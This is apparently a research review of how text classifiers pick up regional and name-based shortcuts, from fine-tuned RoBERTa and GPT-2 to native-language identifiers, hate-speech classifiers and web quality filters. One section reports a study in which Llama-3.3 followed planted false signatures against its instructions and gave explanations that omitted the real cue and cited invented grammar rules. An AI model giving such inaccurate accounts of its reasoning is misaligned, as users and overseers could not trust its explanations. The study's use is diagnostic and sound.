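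In a pretrained language model, each word has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. Fine-tuning also adjusts these numbers. Chew, Lin and colleagues compared each word's nearest neighbours (the words with the most similar embeddings) before and after fine-tuning in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023).

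Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, on Amazon reviews chosen so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. In a set of online comments to which they added no skew, 94 percent of the comments that mentioned Canada were labeled "toxic".

| Word | Associated label | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
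| movie | negative | film, music, picture | flawed, baffled, disappointing |
| book | positive | store, library, cook | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| Canada | toxic | Spain, Australia, Italy | stupid, ridiculous, idiots |

After fine-tuning, the model represented "Canada" much as it represented an insult, so the classifier's final layer is unlikely to distinguish the regional cue from a content cue.

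To measure this, Chew and colleagues found each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, then used a classifier trained on unskewed data to score both sets. The average change in probability is the word's *spurious score*. For "movie" it was 67.4 points after training on the skewed reviews, but 0.09 after training on unskewed ones. For "film", which they hadn't tied to either label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

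The model was 95.7 percent accurate on reviews with the same skew, but 53.3 percent accurate, little better than guessing, on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie". A model trained on unskewed reviews was 95.6 percent accurate on those ordinary reviews. Chew and colleagues made the links hold every time in this experiment, but the embeddings also moved, though less, when the links held 80 or 90 percent of the time.

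Retraining only the final layer on unskewed reviews recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising it from 53.3 to 88.9 percent. So most of the information about content was still in the model, but the original final layer had used it poorly. The remaining gap suggests that the changed embeddings also reduced accuracy.

The spurious score is less reliable for finding unknown shortcuts. In the comments, "Canada" ranked first among the flagged words that annotators confirmed as spurious, but they confirmed only half of the top ten. The method also evaluates each word by itself, although a classifier normally processes words in sentences.

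### What place names bring from pretraining

A simple word-counting classifier has no learned weight for a town that never appeared in its training corpus, but a pretrained model may already represent that town as similar to others in the region. If fine-tuning associates some of those towns with conflict, the association could spread to the others, including towns absent from the newsroom's labelled data.

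Personal names also contain clues to region. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) found that large language models were better than smaller neural networks at predicting which of 99 nationalities a person had from their name alone. Removing every place name from an article may therefore still leave plenty of clues to its region.

Some of these associations involve judgments as well as geography. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), four models' scores differed by an average of 0.126 points depending on whether an institution was in a developed or a developing country. The origin of a person's name made no significant difference, possibly because developers have trained models to avoid that bias.

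Such associations can come from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a model's answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias mainly to this stage. The bias appeared even with invented countries. The Chinese model Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while the French model Mistral rated "Bretherland" highest. Chew and colleagues assumed that a model is unlikely to contain shortcuts for a task before it sees the task's labels. That assumption is reasonable for "book" and "movie" but less safe for country names.

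A shortcut can form even if the embeddings stay fixed. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. Accuracy was 76 percent on unaltered test reviews, 87 percent when the inserted name matched the label and 57 percent when it was misleading. They point out that the model may already have associated these actors with positive or negative sentiment, but the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed to the results.

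### How a name shortcut works inside a model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a similar shortcut through GPT-2, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 film reviews, with one actor's name added only to positive reviews and another's only to negative ones.

Very few examples were enough to mislead the model. When a name appeared in 0.3 percent of the training reviews (72 of them), a misleading actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 percent and on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even at 0.1 percent, with the name matching the label only 80 percent of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. In a corpus of 10,000 stories, 0.3 percent would be 30 stories about one town.

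To find which parts of the model were responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on the same review with the shortcut name and with a random name, then copied internal values from one run to the other. They found two main steps. An early layer adds information to the model's representation of the name. A few attention heads near the end of the model, which move information between positions in the text, then use this information to shift the output towards a label. Copying only the values along this route reproduced 57 percent of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones.

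The heads respond to what the model stored at the name before it processed the words that follow. So a review that names the actor and then says the viewer fell asleep can get a push towards "positive" that the rest of the sentence doesn't remove. Switching off these heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. A town's name in a news story could plausibly work the same way, but the experiment tested only actors' names in a small model.

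Newer and larger models still learn shortcuts when fine-tuned. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on toxic-comment detection and three other classification tasks. All three models did better when the shortcut agreed with the label than when it didn't.

Sun and Troitskii then split the changes that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components and kept only the largest 5 to 20 percent. This reduced the gap by 23 to 68 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They think fine-tuning puts broad patterns of the task into the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, into the small ones. They present this as a hypothesis because, in some cases, removing the small components may simply have moved the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

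In tests on toxic comments, LoRA, a popular method that restricts changes to the model from the start to save memory, left the gap about as large as full fine-tuning did, however tight the restriction was.

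## Documented cases in native-language, protest-news and hate-speech classifiers

The clearest published case of a regional shortcut comes from native-language identification, where a classifier relied on place names instead of writing style. Protest-news and hate-speech classifiers do worse on text from a different country than their training text, but place names are only one of several possible reasons.

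### Native speakers on Reddit

Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the first language of people posting in English on the discussion site Reddit. They used part of an existing collection of posts by people with ten different first languages, including Finnish, Greek, Polish and English. The training set contained about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe, with equal numbers for each language. They tested the network on 32,000 other posts from the same forums and 32,000 from unrelated forums. Its accuracy was 52.5 percent in the Europe-related forums and 25.7 percent elsewhere, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

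A drop like this could come from any difference between the forums, so Kumar and colleagues looked for the words most typical of each group of speakers. The list for Finnish speakers included "finland", "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia", and the list for Polish speakers included "poland", "warsaw" and "tusk", a politician's surname. Nearly all the top words were geographical or political. Balancing the corpus by language had not prevented this, because Finnish speakers still mentioned Finland more often than everyone else.

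They then masked the top words in the test posts by replacing each with the same special token. Masking 20 words per language lowered accuracy in the Europe-related forums from 52.5 to 32.8 percent. Masking 200 per language lowered it only a little further, to 28.5 percent, so a small set of words accounted for most of the classifier's advantage.

Some of that fall may have come from the masking itself, since the classifier had never seen the special token in training. When Kumar and colleagues masked the 20 words in the training posts as well, accuracy was 38.7 percent, still 14 points below the original, even though the new classifier could learn other cues in training.

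An earlier classifier had a similar problem on the same collection of posts. Kumar and colleagues mention that Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner reached 69 percent in 2018 with logistic regression and a wide range of features, but only 36 percent outside the forums about Europe.

### Training against the place names

Masking deletes words that might sometimes be useful, so Kumar and colleagues also tried to make the classifier ignore them. They used *adversarial training*, in which a second network learns to detect unwanted information and the classifier then learns to represent the text so that the second network can't recover that information.

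The unwanted information here was a post's topic profile, ten proportions describing how strongly its words are associated with each group of speakers. For a post x with words w₁ to wₙ and a language y, the proportion is

p(y|x) ∝ p(w₁|y) × … × p(wₙ|y)

where p(w|y) is high if word w is typical of speakers of y. A post about saunas in Helsinki would have a profile that is mostly Finnish, whoever wrote it.

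The main network has two parts: an encoder h, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and a classifier c, which predicts the language from those numbers. The adversary a predicts the topic profile from the same numbers. Training goes like this:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier in the standard way.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and train the adversary to predict the topic profile.
3. Keep the adversary fixed and train the encoder and the classifier to minimize CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(a(h(x)), u), where CE is cross-entropy loss and u is a completely even profile.
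4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The first term in step 3 rewards predicting the language correctly, and the second rewards a representation from which the adversary can do no better than assign each language a probability of one tenth.

Training the encoder against a single adversary didn't work at first. After each round the adversary spread its predictions evenly across the topics, but with more training it could recover them again, because the encoder had only changed how it stored the information. Kumar and colleagues then trained a new adversary in every round, kept all the old ones, and picked one at random at each step. That made it harder for the encoder to store topic information in a form that none of them could detect.

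They tested the method on the Reddit posts and on essays by applicants to American universities, who between them had eleven first languages. The essays answered eight prompts. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar topic, they left each prompt out of training in turn and averaged the eight results.

| Accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, familiar prompts | 62.0% | 61.9% |
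| Essays, new prompt | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Reddit, forums about Europe | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| Reddit, other forums | 25.7% | 22.9% |
| Reddit, forums about Europe, 20 words per language masked | 32.8% | 38.7% |
| Reddit, other forums, 20 words per language masked | 21.0% | 21.6% |

On the essays, the method raised accuracy by about 2 points on new prompts and lowered it almost not at all on familiar ones. On Reddit, it reduced the dependence on place names, since masking them now lowered accuracy by 10 points in the forums about Europe instead of 20. But accuracy in the other forums was lower than without the method.

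The likely reason is that place names were still useful outside the forums about Europe, where masking them reduced the standard classifier's accuracy from 25.7 to 21.0 percent. Finnish speakers probably mention Finland more than other people do wherever they post. The adversarial method weakened this cue, apparently without adding much to replace it, since it was only 0.6 points ahead of the standard classifier when the names were masked. Simply training on masked posts did about as well as the adversarial method on masked test posts, with 38.7 percent accuracy in the forums about Europe and 21.9 percent elsewhere.

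Some evidence suggests that the new classifier relied more on style. It correctly classified the Swedish speaker who had written about "poland proper". Under standard training, the words with the highest attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the network's representation of a post, had all been geographical. Now they were words like "the", "in" and "of", which are plausible evidence because articles and prepositions are hard for people learning English. But researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a model uses, so Kumar and colleagues also measured how sensitive the predicted probability was to each word. By that measure, "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland" were still among the most important words.

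### Large language models and false addresses

Large language models can identify a writer's first language without any labelled examples. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 was 91.7 percent accurate on a standard set of essays by writers with eleven different first languages. When prompted for reasons, it listed spelling errors, sentence structure and phrases translated directly from the first language.

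These explanations may not describe how a model reaches its answer. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues added misleading hints to the end of 440 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers (*Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, 2025). Some essays got a false name and address, such as a common Spanish name and a language school in Madrid. Others got a cultural cliché, such as a remark about drinking a quick espresso at the bar. The prompt told the models to ignore signatures and cultural references and judge only the language.

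The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. With four languages, guessing would score about 25.

| Added to the essay | Whole essay | Names removed | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| False name and address | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| False cultural remark | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

A false signature made the model no better than guessing, despite the instruction. The model never mentioned the signature in its explanations, which sometimes relied on invented grammar rules. The Chinese model Kimi K2 did just as badly, scoring 23.0.

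Automatically removing names and places solved the problem of false signatures but did not remove mentions of espresso. For the results in the last column, Uluslu and colleagues used three separate prompts to analyze grammar, word choice and idioms, and a fourth to classify the essay using only the resulting reports. With this method, misleading hints had almost no effect, but the score on unaltered essays was 23 points lower.

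Uluslu and colleagues suspect that the high scores on unaltered essays come partly from the writers' own cultural references. The names in those essays can't have contributed much, because removing them lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The model could evidently do the task without names, yet its answer followed a name when there was one. The association between Spanish names and Spanish speakers was already in the model rather than learned from a skewed set of labelled essays, and it would be correct in most real texts. Newer models may be better at following the instruction.

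### Dialect classifiers without place names

Dialect identification means determining which national or regional variety of a language someone writes in, and place names can reveal that too.

Dunn and Wong (2022), in *Stability of Syntactic Dialect Classification Over Space and Time*, trained classifiers on tweets from 12 English-speaking countries. The classifier that used individual words scored highest, but its top words for Australia included "melbourne", "sydney" and "turnbull", and those for New Zealand included "auckland" and "jacinda". Only a few of the top words, such as "mate" and "lads", reflected differences in dialect. Dunn and Wong therefore chose a less accurate classifier based on grammatical patterns.

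The word-based classifier continued to perform better across three years of later tweets. Relying on place names can work for a long time when the category is the writer's country, because people in Auckland, for example, keep mentioning the city. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) also attributes part of the success of word-based dialect models to place names and other local content.

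A classifier that uses place names may still work well without them, however. In a 2015 contest on telling similar languages apart, the organizers provided one test set of ordinary newspaper text and another with names replaced by placeholders. The 14 categories included Serbian and Croatian, Czech and Slovak, and the Portuguese of Brazil and Portugal. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best accuracy fell from 95.5 percent on the ordinary text to 94.0 percent on the text with placeholders, and that most other systems also lost only 1 or 2 points.

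The average may understate the effect on the hardest pairs, because it includes easy pairs such as Czech and Slovak, which can be told apart with or without names. Seven of the 14 categories belonged to the three groups that Goutte and colleagues call the most difficult. If the whole loss fell on those seven, it would average about 3 points, which is still small.

Butnaru and Ionescu (2019), in *MOROCO*, obtained a similar result with 33,564 news texts from Romania and Moldova, which share a written standard. With names left in, the features that best separated the two countries included "Moldova", "Romania", "Bucharest" and part of a website's address, "news.ro". Removing the names and retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy from 95.6 percent to 94.1 percent. The retrained classifier relied on spellings such as "cînd" in Moldova and "când" in Romania, both meaning "when".

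Removing names doesn't remove every regional shortcut, because each country's texts also come from its own newspapers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Moldavian versus Romanian Dialect Identification*, Găman and Ionescu (2020) became suspicious because people from Romania and Moldova could label these texts with only about 53 percent accuracy, barely above chance, while the winning classifier in a 2019 contest had an F1 score of 0.895. The classifiers might have been recognising publishers or individual writers instead of countries.

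To check, they took classifiers trained on the news texts and tested them on tweets from other sources and a different period. The classifiers did worse than on news but still clearly better than people. In a 2021 contest on such tweets, the best F1 score was 0.777. Găman and Ionescu conclude that the classifiers had learned real differences in word forms and vocabulary, including some that neither they nor their annotators had known about.

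A stricter test produced much lower scores. *FreCDo* (Găman, Chifu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell apart French-language news from Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland. It masked names and used different websites and search topics for training, validation and testing. The best model was 73.5 percent accurate on the validation texts but only 55.8 percent on the test texts, where always choosing the most common country would give 41.5 percent. Despite the masking, the model still used a regional cue, the word "francs", Switzerland's currency, to recognise Swiss texts.

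Names mattered far more on Reddit than in these news texts, probably because the other evidence was so weak. The Romanian and Moldovan texts average 309 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the spelling of a single common word can reveal the country. Many of the Reddit users write fluent English. When Kumar and colleagues gave a simple classifier only function words, parts of speech and sentence lengths, it was just 21.2 percent accurate in the forums about Europe. In a newsroom, regional cues are therefore likely to have the most influence on short or vague stories.

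### Protest news from India and China

In the 2019 ProtestNews contest, systems classified news articles by whether they reported a protest, rather than by the writer's origin as in the earlier cases. *Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set of 3,429 articles from English-language local news in India. The organizers then tested each system on 686 more articles from India and 1,800 from China. A second task used the same arrangement for single sentences.

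The table gives F1 scores for the organizers' linear classifier baseline and for the three teams with the best averages over both tasks and both countries.

| System | Articles, India | Articles, China | Sentences, India | Sentences, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .83 | .49 | .58 | .20 |
| Best average | .81 | .63 | .70 | .60 |
| Second-best average | .79 | .60 | .65 | .64 |
| Third-best average | .83 | .65 | .66 | .45 |

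The baseline tied for the best score on Indian articles but scored well below the other three systems on Chinese ones. Testing on the Indian set alone would have given no reason to reject it. The second-best team used word representations from a pretrained language model, and its score barely fell on sentences but dropped 19 points on articles.

The contest provides no direct evidence that place names caused the difference in scores. The difference could also come from the share of protests, which was about 22 percent in the Indian articles and 5 percent in the Chinese ones. The F1 score for a category combines the share of flagged articles that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds. It falls when true cases become rarer, even if the classifier behaves as before.

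Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of protests and wrongly flags 5 percent of other articles, in both countries:

| Per 1,000 articles | Protests found | Protests missed | False alarms | F1 for protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 220 protests | 176 | 44 | 39 | .81 |
| China, 50 protests | 40 | 10 | 48 | .58 |

The score drops by 23 points although the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. When the score is averaged over both categories, as the organizers say they did, it drops less, from .88 to .78. So the change in shares could explain a good part of the best system's loss, but probably not all of the baseline's.

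The protests also differed. Caselli, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *PROTEST-ER*, point out that caste protests are specific to India and that the balance between riots and petitions varies by country. Because the two countries have different political systems, different people and organizations appear in the news, and the English in their newspapers also differs. The researchers compared vocabularies using the contest's data for a third task, extracting details of each protest. About 44 percent of the words in the Indian test data were absent from the training data, compared with 54 percent for China.

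In that third task, the best score for identifying where a protest took place was almost 40 points lower for China than for India. For identifying who took part, the difference was only about 10 points. The systems therefore had trouble recognising Chinese place names, but this doesn't show that an article classifier had treated Indian place names as evidence of protest.

Place names could still have played a part. If some Indian towns appeared mostly in protest stories, their names would have helped the baseline on Indian test articles. Chinese articles would have lacked those names, so the classifier would have missed more protests there. Vocabulary missing from the training data would have produced much the same result. Masking place names in the articles from both countries and retraining would help separate the two explanations, but the contest did not include this test.

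Butnaru and Ionescu did run one for a different set of topics. They trained classifiers to sort news into six categories, such as politics and sports, using texts from one country, and tested them on both:

| Training texts | Test texts | Names kept | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | Moldova | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Moldova | Romania | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Romania | Romania | 76.1% | 75.0% |
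| Romania | Moldova | 82.6% | 82.3% |

A classifier trained on Moldovan texts lost more than 24 points on Romanian texts, mostly because the Romanian texts were harder to classify. Even a classifier trained on Romanian texts reached only 76.1 percent on them, so about 7 points of the loss came from using the wrong country's training data. Removing names barely changed this. The same comparison isn't possible for ProtestNews because nobody trained a classifier on Chinese news.

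The Romanian and Moldovan result doesn't rule out that a classifier trained on a corpus like the newsroom's would use a country's name as a shortcut to the topic. Each classifier in that study was trained on text from only one country, and the six topics had similar shares in both countries, so the classifiers had little chance to learn to associate a country's name with a topic.

A classifier doesn't have to perform worse in a new country. Caselli and colleagues mention a later article classifier, built on the pretrained model BERT, with an average F1 score of 90.15 out of 100 on India and China. Its developers used an extended version of the contest's data, so the gain may come from the data as well as the model.

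### Swapping people's names in tweets

Another way to look for a regional cue is to change only the name in a text. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) did this in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, using 8,891 English tweets and four widely used classifiers for hate speech, offensive language, emotion and sentiment. A program replaced people's names with common names from a chosen country, making 50 versions of each tweet per country.

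The table gives the change in how many tweets received each label, compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Hate speech | Offensive | Anger | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% | +5.4% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% | +7.9% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% | +4.2% |

The direction of the bias varied by task. Moroccan names made the emotion classifier much more likely to choose anger, but British names increased the number of hate-speech labels the most.

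The 23.5 percent increase is relative to a small number of hate-speech labels. The count of tweets labelled as not hateful fell by only 0.2 percent, so British names added roughly two hate-speech labels per thousand tweets. That could still matter on a platform with millions of posts.

Replacing names increased negative sentiment for all 15 countries in the study, perhaps because a random name fits a tweet less well than the original. The differences between countries are therefore more informative than the changes from the original tweets.

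Barriere and Cifuentes think the bias comes from pretraining. When a name made a tweet less surprising to the underlying language model, the sentiment classifier was slightly more likely to label it positive. The correlation was only about −0.14, so familiarity explains at most a small part of the differences.

The labelled data could be another cause. If British and American names appeared often in the hateful posts used for training, the hate-speech classifier could have learned to associate those names with hate. Barriere and Cifuentes didn't examine those posts, so their results show that the classifiers respond differently to names from different countries, but not why. They also changed only the names of people, and a classifier might treat place names differently.

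### Hate speech across English-speaking countries

Hate-speech classifiers probably work better in some countries than in others. Tonneau and colleagues found that English-language hate-speech datasets contain too many tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom, and too few from India, Nigeria and Pakistan, relative to the number of English speakers in each country. They could determine the author's location for only 8 percent of the English posts, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

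Tonneau and colleagues expect two kinds of error in the neglected countries. A classifier may miss abuse of groups that are rarely targets elsewhere, such as the Fulani in Nigeria. It may also flag harmless language, such as a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in Britain. Both predictions are plausible, but the researchers studied the datasets and didn't measure any classifier's errors.

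Checking them is difficult because builders of English datasets say so little about where their material comes from. None of those in the survey gave the origin of both the posts and the annotators. About two thirds of the builders of Spanish and Arabic datasets gave both, and the origins at least partly matched. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) presents a dataset of 1,580 English posts, each with a separate label from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. A developer can use it to test a classifier more carefully, by scoring it against each country's labels.

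*Geographic Dialect Bias in Multiclass Classification Models*, a conference abstract by Sidney Wong, describes two classifiers. One detects hate speech and offensive language and was trained on American tweets. The other detects homophobic and transphobic language and was trained on Indian YouTube comments in English. Wong ran both on monthly samples of tweets from New Zealand, the United States and India from 2018 to 2023.

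Both classifiers showed an increase in abusive language in all three countries, but there were many false positives among the New Zealand tweets. Tweets containing the word "bugger", for example, were often classified as offensive when they weren't. Some of the increase in New Zealand could therefore reflect more frequent harmless use of such words.

The "bugger" errors have a different cause from those on Reddit. "Bugger" is a content cue whose meaning depends on the country, like "fregar" in Spanish, rather than a place name that happened to accompany abuse in the training data. Making the classifier ignore region therefore wouldn't correct the errors, but training it on New Zealand examples with local labels might. The abstract gives no error rates for the three countries, so it's unclear how much worse the classifiers did in New Zealand than where their training data came from.

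None of these studies follows a single deployed classifier from training on a regionally skewed corpus to the discovery of its shortcut after the corpus was rebalanced. Wong comes closest, since the classifiers stayed fixed while the country and year changed, but did not rebalance the data.

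## Classifiers that select training text for language models

Language models learn largely from web pages selected by classifiers. Much of the web makes poor training text (repeated legal notices, spam, stray computer code), and nobody could sort billions of pages by hand. A *quality filter* scores how closely a page resembles writing that the developers consider good, and a *language identifier* scores how likely the page is to be in the language they want, such as English. Developers then discard the low-scoring pages or sample them less often. If either classifier gives pages lower scores because of a region's names or writing style, the training data will include less text from that region, and few people would notice.

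### Learning "quality" from a reference corpus

Developers train many quality filters without anyone labelling pages as good or bad. They pick a trusted *reference corpus*, such as Wikipedia, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Their reference corpus had 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The ordinary web text was 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A logistic regression classifier told the two apart with 91.7 percent accuracy on held-out text.

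Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a score means. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and sees equal amounts of both kinds of text, a page x scores

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding that page in the reference corpus and in ordinary web text. So a page scores well if it is typical of the reference corpus and also unusual for the web.

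A place name can affect this ratio. Suppose a region supplies 4 percent of ordinary web pages but only 1 percent of the reference corpus, and in both sets its capital's name appears on half of the region's pages and on no others. The name is then four times as common in web text. If the other words are independent of it, a page that would otherwise score 50 percent scores 20 percent when it contains the name.

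Reference corpora are regionally skewed. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common sources in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection included the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were US presidents. But ordinary English web text also leans towards the United States and Britain, and a classifier can only learn from the differences between that text and the reference corpus.

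The regional cue could be accurate here, because a page that mentions Washington may be more likely to come from the reference corpus. The problem arises when developers treat resemblance to that corpus as quality. The rebuilt filter gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets. It also scored English exam essays on whether advertisements exaggerate 67 percentage points higher than essays on a comparison question, after accounting for the essays' grades.

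Some newer filters learn from a language model's ratings instead. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how Llama 3 rated 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value to help build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages. A smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings, and the developers kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92 percent of the data. The filter for DCLM, another large collection, still uses a reference corpus. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the filter's examples of good text are ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and OpenHermes, a set of instructions with answers.

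### Deciding which pages are English

A language identifier is a classifier that sorts text by language. FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, includes only pages that the identifier fastText scores at 0.65 or more for English, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of crawled pages pass this filter.

Names could mislead a language identifier much as they misled the native-language classifier on Reddit. "Warszawa" is far more common in Polish text than in English, so it counts as evidence for Polish even in an English page about the city. The other words in a long English article would easily outweigh one name, but those in a short product page full of names might not. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) warns that identifiers can depend on a few shallow features, which makes them unreliable when those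 features appear in text in another language.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Web pages rarely come with information about who wrote them, but many sites have an "About" page. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with such a page from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. They also took one other page at random from each site and tested the filters on that page.

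To locate the sites, they ran a program that finds place names and uses context to identify each place, distinguishing Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt, for example. They assigned each site the country that its About page mentioned most often. This identified a country for 63 percent of the sites, whereas web address endings like ".uk" would have covered only 10 percent. They checked 200 About pages by hand and estimated that 91 percent of the labels were correct.

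Nine of the ten filters had learned from text:

- Four were quality classifiers of the GPT-3 type. All four had the same negative examples, from Common Crawl, and differed only in the reference corpus.
- One was a language model trained on Wikipedia, which scored pages by how predictable their wording was.
- Four were language identifiers: fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect.

The tenth, Gopher, was a set of 19 fixed rules about length, repetition, symbols and common English words.

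For most of the learned filters, Lucy and colleagues looked at which pages scored in the bottom and top 10 percent. Many pages had tied scores on CLD2 and langdetect, so the bottom groups for those filters were 5.2 and 8.7 percent. For Gopher, they used its published cutoffs.

The four quality classifiers used the same negative examples, so any difference between them had to come from the reference corpus. The table shows which topic had the largest share of its pages in the top 10 percent and which had the largest share in the bottom 10 percent. A filter with no preference would put 10 percent of every topic's pages in each group.

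| Reference corpus | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | research and universities, 26% | cleaning and other services, 22% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | news and media, 28% | personal blogs, 21% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 32% | real estate, 20% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | news and media, 27% | homes, 21% |

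The classifiers also favoured pages by people in certain jobs. The Reddit-based classifier put 43 percent of game developers' pages in its top group, while the Wikipedia-based one favoured sopranos and composers. All four classifiers gave home inspectors' pages low scores. When a page used more of the vocabulary typical of its author's job, its score rose if the job was favoured, and stayed the same or fell if the job was disfavoured. This suggests that the classifiers were responding to topic words, as one would expect from their training.

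The type of model also affected the rankings. The language model and the classifier, both trained on Wikipedia, ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38). The language model's ranking was much closer to fastText's (0.86), even though fastText only identifies languages.

### Removal rates by region

Lucy and colleagues found that several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. Under Gopher's fixed rules, the removal rates for some of the regions were:

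| Region | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Southern Asia | 30% |
| South-eastern Asia | 29% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Northern America | 26% |

So 69 of every 100 pages from Eastern Asia survived, compared with 74 from Northern Europe, and Eastern Asia's share of the remaining text would shrink by about 7 percent relative to Northern Europe's. This modest difference can't be a learned shortcut, because Gopher's rules weren't learned from data. It arose because pages from the two regions differed in length, repetition or the other things the rules check. A gap of similar size in a learned filter could have equally ordinary causes.

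The gap was larger for CLD2, a learned filter that removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Part of this was due to topic, because 29 percent of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about industrial equipment, and CLD2 removed 13 percent of that cluster. If it had removed the region's other pages at its average rate of 5.2 percent, its removal rate for Eastern Asia would have been about 7.5 percent, or 1.4 times the average. So the equipment sites probably don't account for the whole difference.

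Lucy and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression that predicted each learned filter's scores from a page's topic, its length, its continent, whether an individual or an organization ran the site, and whether the country was mainly English-speaking. With all these factors included, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent for all four language identifiers. For the quality classifiers, many topics mattered more than any other factor. The analysis used whole continents, so it doesn't show which parts of Asia scored lowest after accounting for topic and length.

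The team examined individual paragraphs that the identifiers had scored as non-English and found two explanations. Some paragraphs were in English but contained the names of products, people or places from countries where English isn't the main language. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its text in translation. Identifiers usually give one score to the whole page, so a Chinese translation at the bottom can get the English text above it thrown out.

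Only the first explanation involves a regional shortcut. The second results from scoring whole pages, and an identifier that ignored names would still remove those pages. Across regions, English scores tended to fall as the share of non-English paragraphs rose (the average correlation was −0.79), but this correlation does not separate the two causes.

The study may also understate the losses, because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English. Any English page that scored lower was missing from their data.

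### School newspapers in the United States

Gururangan and colleagues looked for regional differences within one country and one kind of writing. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and scored them with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter. They matched 968 of the schools to data on their size and surroundings.

With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county. Doubling the median home value in the school's ZIP code was associated with a 1-point higher score, as was an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a college degree. All the measured school characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores, so two schools in similar places could still score very differently.

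Subject matter had much larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5.

The comparison between schools didn't account for topic or length. If rural students write more about school events and less about national politics, their newspapers would score lower even with a filter that ignored location. The study is therefore good evidence that the filter scored newspapers from different places unequally, but weak evidence that it had learned to recognise those places. The study also measured scores, not which texts would be removed. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores instead of applying a single cutoff, so a low-scoring page could still be kept.

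### Audits of newer filters

More recent audits still find unequal treatment, but none of those below repeats the geographic test from *AboutMe* on the English quality filters used to build DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The language-identification result probably still applies in part, because FineWeb uses fastText, one of the identifiers that Lucy and colleagues tested.

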